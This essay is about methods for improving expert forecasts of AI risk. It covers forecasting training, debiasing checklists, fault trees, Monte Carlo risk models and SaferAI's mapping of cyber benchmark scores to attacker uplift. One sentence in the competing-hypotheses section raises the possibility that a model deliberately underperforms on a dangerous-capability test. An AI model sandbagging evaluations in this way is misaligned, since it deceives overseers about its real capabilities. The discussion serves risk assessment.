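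Evidence that checklists work in surgery doesn't show that they can improve probability estimates. A nurse can look up whether a patient has had antibiotics, and if not, everyone knows what to do next. But an expert can honestly say they have considered the base rate and still leave a bad estimate unchanged, and colleagues can't see how well they considered it. Surgeons also find out within a month whether their patients survived, much sooner than experts can check most estimates of AI risk. A checklist for judgement therefore needs its own evidence that it makes people more accurate, not just that it makes them feel more careful.

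### An hour of training

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock helped to lead in the American intelligence tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to get either no training or an online course of less than an hour, then scored their forecasts on 100 to 150 questions about real events each year for four years. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were better by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. In the first year, they averaged 0.19, while the untrained forecasters averaged 0.21. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.25.

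From the third year, the course used the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the items they had used in explaining a forecast, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of forecasts made with different items.

| Item | Error it can guard against | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes: how often do similar events happen? | Neglect of base rates | 0.17 |
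| **H**unt for the right information | Relying on what comes to mind | 0.38 |
| **A**djust forecasts as news arrives | Sticking to an old number | 0.44 |
| **M**athematical and statistical models | Inconsistent intuition | 0.26 |
| **P**ost-mortem analysis of past forecasts | Failing to learn from mistakes | 1.04 |
| **S**elect how much effort each question deserves | Wasted effort | 0.26 |
| **K**now the power players and what they want | Ignoring motives | 0.36 |
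| **N**orms and protocols of institutions | Ignoring how decisions get made | 0.44 |
| **O**ther perspectives | Seeing only one side | 0.63 |
| **W**ildcards and accidents | Overconfidence | 0.40 |
| No item ticked | | 0.37 |

Comparison classes were the only checklist item significantly linked to better accuracy, and forecasters ticked it for fewer than one explanation in ten. The items for post-mortems and other perspectives were linked to worse accuracy. Chang and colleagues think this is true of post-mortems because people carry them out after a bad forecast. The result for comparison classes could also be misleading, since better forecasters may simply think of them more often. The analysis also treated thousands of explanations as independent, although many came from the same people, so it overstates how certain these differences are.

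The randomised comparison is much stronger, but it can't show why the course worked. In the first year, a third group learned from a different list to question their views, imagine the best and worst plausible cases, and explore their assumptions. This group improved by 11%, almost the same as the group that learned about comparison classes and models. Something the two courses shared, perhaps only the encouragement to think harder, may explain much of the gain. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often that year, which accounted for part of the gain. A dummy course of the same length would have helped to separate these effects. The researchers also left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so the course would look more effective than it was if it drove away weaker forecasters.

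A gain of 6 to 12% is still very good for an hour's effort. Open Philanthropy called the result especially compelling in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* and paid for a calibration game for its staff. But the result came from short-range questions about things like missile tests and no-fly zones.

### Reviewing someone else's proposal

In *Before You Make That Big Decision* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2011), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published a twelve-question checklist for executives who have to approve a team's recommendation. They doubted that people can detect their own biases but thought a reviewer might detect other people's. The questions are given here in shortened form.

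| Question | Error |
|---|---|
| Does the team stand to gain from the recommendation? | Self-interest |
| Has the team fallen in love with it? | Liking something makes it seem safer |
| Did anyone on the team disagree? | Groupthink |
| Does the case rest on one memorable success? | Misleading analogy |
| Did the team consider credible alternatives? | Confirmation bias |
| What would you want to know in a year, and can you find it out now? | Availability |
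| Where did the numbers come from? | Anchoring |
| Is the team assuming that success in one area carries over to another? | Halo effect |
| Is the team attached to its past decisions? | Sunk costs |
| Is the expected case too optimistic? | Overconfidence |
| Is the worst case bad enough? | Neglect of disasters |
| Is the team too cautious? | Fear of losses |

The questions make sense for an AI company's board. A board that asks where a "0.1% risk" came from, for example, might learn that someone copied it from the previous model's report. But the last three questions can push an estimate in opposite directions, so a reviewer who has already decided can press whichever one supports that decision.

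The article supports the approach with a McKinsey survey of about 1,000 business decisions, in which companies that worked to reduce bias had returns up to seven percentage points higher. This is weak evidence because managers described both the process and the result, and those whose investments had succeeded may have remembered a more careful process than they followed. The survey also didn't test the twelve questions.

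The same three authors proposed the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). It targets the halo effect, in which a good overall impression biases how people judge each detail. The decision-makers first agree on a few separate attributes. For a model release, these might be how much the model helps attackers, how well its safeguards hold, and how quickly the company could withdraw it. Different people then score each attribute from the evidence, without seeing the other scores. The group waits until all the scores are in before discussing an overall verdict, and can use intuition at that stage.

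Kahneman had used this approach as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score six traits one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the army's previous interviews had been almost useless for predicting how well recruits would do. The sum of the six scores did much better, and the final intuitive rating did just as well.

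Research on hiring supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated an average correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also use the same questions for every candidate, so separate scoring can't explain the whole difference. Employers can learn over the years which traits matter, whereas nobody has a record of which released models led to catastrophes and which didn't.

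### The Golden Rule

J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe turned decades of forecasting research into a checklist of 28 guidelines in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2015). Their rule is "be conservative", meaning that a forecast should agree with what people already know about the situation and about which methods work.

Six of the guidelines concern how to set up the problem, such as hiding a forecast's purpose from the forecasters so that they can't favour a convenient answer. Another six are about judgement, including writing down reasons against one's forecast and combining independent forecasts. Ten cover extending past figures, for example by shrinking a trend towards zero when the figures are unstable. Four are about models of cause and effect, which should, for example, include every important variable. The last two are to combine different methods and to avoid adjusting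 the result by instinct.

The three authors found 105 papers with relevant experimental comparisons, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. On average, ignoring a single guideline increased the error by more than 40%. However, the authors selected and summarised the papers themselves, in support of their own theory. The comparisons also tested guidelines one at a time, often on business and economic figures with long records, so they don't show how much the whole checklist would help a panel with little data. In their reply, *Is There a Golden Rule?* (2015), Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos gave two examples in which following the rule made forecasts worse, and argued that the right method depends on the situation.

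### Imagining failure and arguing the other side

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem to counter overconfidence in plans. The leader tells the team to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person then writes down, alone, why it failed. This makes criticism part of the task, so people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in *Back to the Future* (1989) that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for events they were told were certain. Whether people imagined the event in the past or the future made little difference, and the experiments didn't measure whether the explanations were correct. The research therefore doesn't support the claim Klein based on it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), where he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people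 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

In a more direct test, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. But nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was more accurate. With AI risk, experts who spend an hour imagining how a model causes a disaster may also find the disaster more probable merely because they can now picture it. A panel could limit this by also imagining that ten years have passed without a disaster, and explaining why.

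Considering the opposite means writing down reasons one's answer might be wrong. This technique has better evidence than the premortem. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Students told to be as fair as possible still judged the study they agreed with to be better. Students did not do this when told to ask themselves how they would have judged each study if its results had gone the other way.

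The method also counteracts anchoring, at least partly. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to German car experts and mentioned either a high or a low price before asking for a valuation. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. When experts first had to say why the price mentioned might be wrong, the difference fell to about 350 marks. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a later experiment in which training people to give such reasons also reduced anchoring. They add that just knowing about anchoring doesn't help.

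Asking for too many reasons can make bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found it hard to think of so many. A panel should ask for only two or three reasons.

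### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

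An AI model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills, may have underperformed deliberately, or may have been tested with faulty software. The low score fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. If the model does well on almost the same task in ordinary use, that counts against the first explanation. The table makes this easy to see, but counting the evidence that doesn't fit each explanation ignores how strong each piece of evidence is and how probable each explanation was to begin with.

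The technique has done badly in tests with professionals. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known correct answer. The trained analysts didn't follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami report that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who didn't.

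Simple arithmetic helped far more. Many analysts gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Correcting this and then averaging the analysts' answers cut the error by 61%. An organiser can do both without asking the experts to think differently.

### Lists of biases for AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied this kind of psychology to human extinction in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). Of the dozen or so biases he covered, scope neglect is especially relevant to large disasters. In one experiment, people were willing to pay $80 to save 2,000 birds but only $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky argued that a risk to 100 million people similarly does not feel ten times as bad as a risk to 10 million. This is another reason to keep severity out of a question about likelihood.

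In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had done no better than amateurs, and advised readers to ask whether a prediction rests on a model, a trend, an analogy or only the speaker's authority. AI Impacts later reported that spreadsheet errors had made some groups of predictions look more alike than they were. The advice doesn't depend on those figures, but nobody has shown that following it makes people more accurate.

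Davies and Roy-Stang review twenty biases and collect remedies for most of them. The remedies that have worked in experiments usually change the task. In a repeat of the Linda experiment, small payments for correct answers cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. The rate was 17% among people who could consult two others. Recording one's reasoning at the time of a forecast reduced hindsight bias, the feeling afterwards that one knew the outcome all along. Warnings were less effective. In a study of financial decisions, telling people about herd behaviour didn't stop them from following the herd. However, a definition and an example did reduce several errors among operations managers.

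All of this evidence comes from other subjects. Davies and Roy-Stang describe no trial of a checklist on estimates of AI risk, and the tests they suggest are still only proposals. One would test whether mentioning 2050 pulls experts' dates for advanced AI towards that year. Another would test whether people give a higher probability to a named company creating human-level AI this century than to anyone creating it.

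The organisers of a panel such as LEAP could test a checklist directly by giving it to a random half of the panel's members, giving the other half a dummy task of the same length, and scoring both on AI questions that close within a year. If the benefit were as small as in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and LEAP might be just large enough.

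### When the past is a poor guide

Comparison classes have the best record of any item in CHAMPS KNOW, but they could make some AI forecasts worse. A forecaster who starts from past cases and adjusts cautiously will predict advances too late whenever a field speeds up. This may partly explain why both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

Climate forecasting provides a clear example. In *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (2009), Green and Armstrong, who also co-wrote the Golden Rule, argued with Willie Soon that "no change" was an appropriate benchmark for forecasting the world's temperature. Since 1850, its average error for forecasts 20 years ahead had been only 0.18°C. They thought this was so accurate that even a perfect forecast would be unlikely to help governments. Their data ended in 2007, and by 2024 the world was more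 than half a degree warmer. The long record made "no change" look safe, but most of it came from a period when people were emitting much less carbon dioxide.

Defenders of conservatism can reply that this misused the rule. A forecast that has to agree with everything people know must account for the physics of carbon dioxide as well as the temperature record. By the same reasoning, a conservative forecast of AI benchmark scores would extend a steady upward trend rather than assume that progress will stop. This is a good answer, but it makes the rule less useful in a dispute. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about what past experience shows, so each could have called its own estimate conservative.

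Another reply is that a comparison class is only a starting point. Karger and colleagues expect the most useful forecasters of existential risk to be people who keep updating their short-range forecasts, rather than visionaries who see decades ahead. This works as long as warning signs arrive in time. If a dangerous change takes weeks, a forecaster who begins at 0.1% and updates twice a year may never catch up. Karger and colleagues also suggest training people in simulated worlds to tell stable systems, which tend to return to normal, from unstable ones, in which each change speeds up the next. This is the right skill to teach, because forecasters need to know when to trust the past. It is unknown whether anyone can learn it well enough to judge AI.

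Disregarding the past also leads to errors. Experts expected too much of AI in METR's programming trial and too much of climate technology in the 2022 tournament. It is therefore sensible to use two base rates, one for how often the event has happened and one for how often similar trends have continued.

Lists of biases create a different problem when two camps already disagree, because each can use the list to dismiss the other. A sceptic can say that people who fear AI have seen too many frightening films and overestimate how likely a detailed story is. Someone who fears AI can reply that the sceptic expects the future to resemble the past and can't imagine an unprecedented disaster. Both diagnoses are on Davies and Roy-Stang's list, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

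Knowing more doesn't protect people from this. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, 2006) reports experiments in which the participants who knew most about politics were among the most biased in judging arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that people, including more intelligent people, generally think they are less biased than others. Yudkowsky closed his chapter with a warning about this danger. He told readers who suspect someone of a bias to look for factual mistakes first, and wrote that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters.

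A defender of bias lists could say that the problem is how people use them. Experts can apply a list to their own estimates before they see anyone else's, and they can write reasons against their own view instead of labelling their opponents. This seems right, but experts who check themselves lose the advantage Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony were counting on, that outsiders see biases more easily. One compromise is to have a reviewer from the other camp ask the questions and to allow only objections about facts or numbers.

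### Ten items for a panel

The following list keeps the items with some evidence behind them and adds a few that are untested but take little effort. It leaves out analysis of competing hypotheses.

| Item | Error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could a stranger tell whether the event had happened? | Ambiguity | Little on accuracy, but scoring is impossible without it |
| 2. Write down an answer before hearing anyone else's. | Anchoring, deference | Good: many experiments on groups |
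| 3. Say who would gain from a high or low answer. | Self-interest | Untested |
| 4. Find how often similar events have happened. | Neglect of base rates | Moderate: part of a randomised course, but only correlations for the item itself |
| 5. Check whether that rate is changing, and extend the trend. | Misplaced conservatism | Weak: trends beat individual forecasters in one tournament |
| 6. Judge the main factors separately before the total. | Halo effect | Moderate in hiring, untested for rare risks |
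| 7. Give two reasons why the answer is too high and two why it is too low. | Confirmation bias, anchoring | Good in the laboratory, including with experts |
| 8. Imagine that the forecast missed badly, in each direction, and explain why. | Overconfidence | Weak: lowers confidence, with no known effect on accuracy |
| 9. Ask for the same probability in another form and correct any conflict. | Incoherent answers | Moderate: large gain for 50 analysts when combined with averaging |
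| 10. Record the reasons and a date for checking them. | Hindsight bias | Moderate in the laboratory |

Suppose Nadia, a security specialist, considers the earlier forecast about a cyberattack in 2027 that closes an American hospital to emergency patients for at least 24 hours and is publicly linked to AI. The forecast is worded precisely enough to pass the first item on the checklist. She privately writes down a probability of 15%. She also notes that her employer sells security software to hospitals, which gives her a reason to see the danger as high.

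She then looks for similar events (all the figures here are invented). About ten hospitals a year have had to turn patients away for that long after an attack. Officials have never blamed AI in such a case, so she looks at attacks on all kinds of organisations. Of about 400 a year, officials blamed AI in none three years ago, one the year after and four last year. The chance that they do so for at least one of ten hospital attacks depends on which rate she uses:

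| Rate per attack | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|
| Three-year average, 0.42% | 4% |
| Last year's rate, 1% | 10% |
| Another fourfold rise, 4% | 34% |

A forecaster who stopped at the three-year average would have said 4%. Nadia rules out that estimate because the rate is clearly rising, and she gives the other two equal weight, so her forecast is 22%.

Next she considers separately whether attackers will use AI, whether investigators will notice, and whether anyone will say so in public. She is sure that attackers will use AI but doubtful about the other two, and realises that her original 15% was mostly about attackers using it. Her estimate should be lower because hospitals fear lawsuits and investigators often can't tell how an attacker found a weakness. It should be higher because federal agencies want to warn other hospitals and investigators are getting better at spotting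 AI. She finds the reasons for a lower estimate slightly stronger and cuts the chance of another fourfold rise from 50% to 40%, which brings her estimate down to 19%.

Imagining that she was far too high, she thinks of a year in which one attack on a hospital chain closed several hospitals at once. She goes back to the records and finds that the ten closures a year came from only about five separate attacks. With five chances instead of ten, the estimate falls to

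$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.99^5) + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.96^5) \approx 10\%$$

The next day she estimates the chance that the event won't happen and writes 88%. Added to her 10%, this makes 98%, which is close enough to 100% that she leaves both estimates alone. She records the 10%, her reasons and a date in July 2027 when she will count the official statements again. At last year's rate there should be about two by then, or about eight if the number has risen fourfold again.

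## Splitting a risk into steps that experts can estimate

Nadia found a mistake in her first estimate by splitting the question into parts. Engineers have used the same idea since the early 1960s to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. For example, an analyst can estimate the chance of a meltdown in a type of reactor that has never had one by combining the failure records of its pumps and valves. With AI risk, many of the parts have no record, so experts have to estimate those as well, hoping that several small questions are easier to answer than one large one.

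### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts from one event and works forwards to its possible consequences. Suppose an attacker gets into a hospital's network, and there is a 70% chance that staff notice in time to stop the attack. If they don't, there is an 80% chance that the hospital can restore its records from backups within hours. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the chance of each outcome.

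| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the attack | 0.7 | 70% |
| Records return within hours | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |
| Long closure | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |

The 80% has to be the chance that backups work after an attack that staff failed to notice. An attacker who goes unnoticed for weeks has time to damage the backups, so a figure for backups in general could be much too high.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the emergency department closes if the records and the backups both fail, or if the hospital loses its link to the ambulance service. The first pair forms an AND gate, because both failures have to happen. If the records have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the backups then have a 20% chance of failing too, the result is 2%. The ambulance link forms an OR gate with that pair, because either cause is enough. If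 the link has a 1% chance of failing, and the two causes are independent, the chance of a closure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)(1 - 0.01) = 2.98\%$$

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used event trees to set out what could follow from an event such as a broken pipe, and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail when needed.

### The risk equation

For harm that people cause deliberately, analysts often multiply four factors:

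$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much hospitals will lose to extortion next year. The figures below are invented. For each factor, the truth is equally likely to fall above or below the best guess, and it has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.

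| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Product | $0.5 million | $60 million | $7.2 billion |

None of the three products is a good summary. The range from $0.5 million to $7.2 billion is far too wide, because all four factors are very unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If they are independent, the chance that all four exceed their high values is one in 160,000.

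The $60 million is misleading for a different reason. The best guess for damage per success is $5 million, but the true figure could easily be five times higher or five times lower. The higher figure would add $20 million per success, while the lower one would remove only $4 million, so the average is higher than the best guess. Multiplying four such uncertain factors makes the difference larger.

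A Monte Carlo simulation deals with both problems. A computer draws one value for each factor from its range, with values near the best guess more likely, and multiplies the four. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the results. If each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results lie between $5 million and $724 million. The average is about $189 million, three times the $60 million given by multiplying the best guesses. A budget of $60 million would cover the damage in half of the simulated years but fall far short of the average loss.

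### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris, applies this equation to AI. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues set out its method in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack, and keeps a small number of plausible combinations that represent the rest.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and split the chance of success into steps that the attacker must complete.
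3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline, and it draws heavily on incident reports and statistics.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, from which experts can infer the value of a factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model with a given score. The change from the baseline is the uplift.
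6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Splitting a risk into smaller steps (step 2) makes each one easier to match to a benchmark and shows where a defence would do the most good. But if the steps are too small, experts may each imagine a different way of completing them, and the combined estimate may describe an attack that none of them had in mind. A broader question, such as "Will the attackers get in?", also lets an expert allow for methods nobody has listed.

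In step 5, experts see a benchmark task and assume that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They estimate, for instance, how often a criminal group using that model would succeed at one step of an attack. Repeating the question with about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that maps benchmark performance to probability. The team can then use the curve to get an estimate for any new model without consulting the experts again.

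Murray and colleagues had tried this in a pilot published in March 2025, which covered a single step, the creation and use of malware against a large company. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, a rough measure of difficulty. For the five tasks in the pilot, these times ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

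The researchers invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend, two left after an hour, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two who had misread what they were asked. They told the experts that a group without AI would succeed 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts estimated that the models of that time would raise this to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

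The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of the width of that last range comes from the disagreement between them. These are the estimates in the published table for the second-hardest task.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that competition tasks are isolated puzzles while real operations are messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Estimates within each group converged during discussion, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. With five people, this could easily be chance. Still, the two groups never heard each other's reasons, and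 a final joint session would have shown whether either argument could persuade the other group.

The design may also have affected the curve. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Starting everyone at 25% could have held the early estimates down through anchoring. Giving each expert a few tasks in random order would reduce the pressure to keep raising estimates, and asking some experts for their own baseline would reveal any anchoring.

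### Nine models of cyberattack

The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), came nine months later. It contains nine risk models, with attackers ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies. It measures harm in dollars and uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for.

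Before asking about AI, Murray and colleagues on the SaferAI team tested whether their review process could catch bad baseline figures. They sent one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. They had raised the estimate for one step from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. They had cut another from 90% to 25%, and he said he didn't expect that step to be much of an obstacle.

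This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was only one reviewer, he knew that the scenario might contain false values, and two of the changes were very large. The published log includes his comments only on the three false values. A reviewer who objected to all twelve values would have caught the same three, so a better test would also count objections to the genuine ones.

The team then approached 43 experts about estimating uplift, and nine agreed. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, using a modified Delphi procedure with two rounds of estimates. In each round, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, 50 estimates in all, and gave a range and a reason for each. Such a study takes weeks or months of part-time work, so the researchers skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

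The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. These disagreements matter for anyone who wants a total in dollars. If two experts put the chance of success at 40% and 60%, their totals differ by a factor of 1.5, but if they expect 100 and 1,000 attackers, their totals differ by a factor of ten.

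Some experts also seem to have judged their own uncertainty poorly. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, though private knowledge could justify a narrow one. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

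In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk models estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight, so this result mostly does not reflect human judgement. In the remaining two scenarios, risk appeared to fall partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

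Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They see more value in comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, and they publish the details so that critics can say which figure they reject. Unlike a single estimate, these details let someone who thinks the total for ransomware is too high say whether the problem is the number of gangs, their success rate or the size of the losses.

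The method would be harder to apply to biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of recorded breaches, whereas biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that never took place. It recommends panels that include people who know weapons and defences as well as biology. But at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants complained that few experts understand both a field of risk and how AI develops, and some doubted that formal elicitation would work for knowledge so technical and new.

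### When models solve the whole benchmark

Cybench was a sensible choice for the pilot because models at the time failed most of its tasks. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them, and in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all of the 35 Cybench tasks the company used, in each of ten attempts. The company said Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models.

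On the pilot's curve, Mythos Preview therefore gets the highest value, 40% to 65%. Every stronger model will get the same value, because a model can't score above 100%. In September Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, but the curve can't show the improvement. It also can't distinguish between rival models with the same score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A mapping that used only those benchmarks would assign both models the same risk, even if the tests had missed differences between them.

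One remedy is a harder benchmark, such as CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. But experts would have to make new estimates for each benchmark, and a study that takes months may finish just as models reach the maximum score. The larger cyber study still leaves some room for models to improve, because a perfect score on Cybench alone doesn't put a model in its "saturated" category. The model must also solve very hard tasks on BountyBench, where the best score the study used was 12.5%.

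Saturation at least lets people check some of the experts' reasoning. Group B in the pilot had doubted that success at isolated puzzles would carry over to messy real operations. External testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. This supports Group A, but the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders, and the model failed to complete another simulation, based on industrial equipment. Group B's doubts therefore still have some force.

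Real attacks would be a better test. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. If attacks don't rise, they would have to revise the model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models, defences and criminals' preferred methods all change at once.

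### Too many steps or too many routes

Splitting a risk into steps can also bias the estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

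Yudkowsky identified real weaknesses in this kind of reasoning, although a single upset can't show that 2% was wrong. People forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, so their chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the overall probability is 14% instead of 2%. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

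This is consistent with Bar-Hillel's experiment, in which people judged a whole series at once and overestimated the chance of drawing seven red marbles in a row. They could have corrected their error by multiplying the separate chances, because they knew that each was exactly 90%. An expert on AI doesn't know the exact chance of each step. If she puts each of seven steps at 80% when the right figure is 90%, multiplying them will give her 21% instead of 48%.

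Listing separate routes to an outcome can raise the total estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge an event more probable when its parts are described. They asked Stanford students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death. Students who considered natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% and 53%. A panel that estimates ten routes to an AI disaster and adds them up may therefore get a higher total than one that estimates the disaster directly.

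Leaving routes out can also bias an estimate. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the tree with several main branches removed. Their share for "other" should have risen to about 47%, but rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of error. SaferAI's models are exposed to this problem because, for simplicity, they give a probability of zero to any route the team hasn't included.

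The two biases are related, because every step that a disaster requires is also a point at which the disaster could fail to happen. Someone who lists six necessary steps has therefore described six ways to be safe. Support theory predicts that this detail will make safety seem more likely, while a list of six routes to disaster will make disaster seem more likely. A panel could estimate the risk using both lists and compare the totals. A large difference would show that the panel's answer depends on how the questions are laid out.

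In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared direct estimates of quantities with estimates built up from parts. Splitting made estimates much more accurate when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of it, but it could make them less accurate when people already had a reasonable sense of the answer. Most AI risks are more like the first kind of question, but the experiments used quantities with known values, which are easier to break up correctly than an unprecedented disaster.

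### Steps that fail together

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through cables that served several safety systems and disabled many of the systems at once. An analyst who assumed the systems failed independently and multiplied their failure rates would have thought this almost impossible.

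Dependence between the factors can matter more than any single estimate. In the extortion example, the average yearly loss was $189 million when the four factors were independent. But the same developments could raise all four. Better tools, for example, could attract more groups and also make each attempt more likely to succeed. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5 on the scale of ratios, the average rises to about $880 million and the 95th percentile rises from $724 million to $2.7 billion, even though the best guesses still multiply to $60 million.

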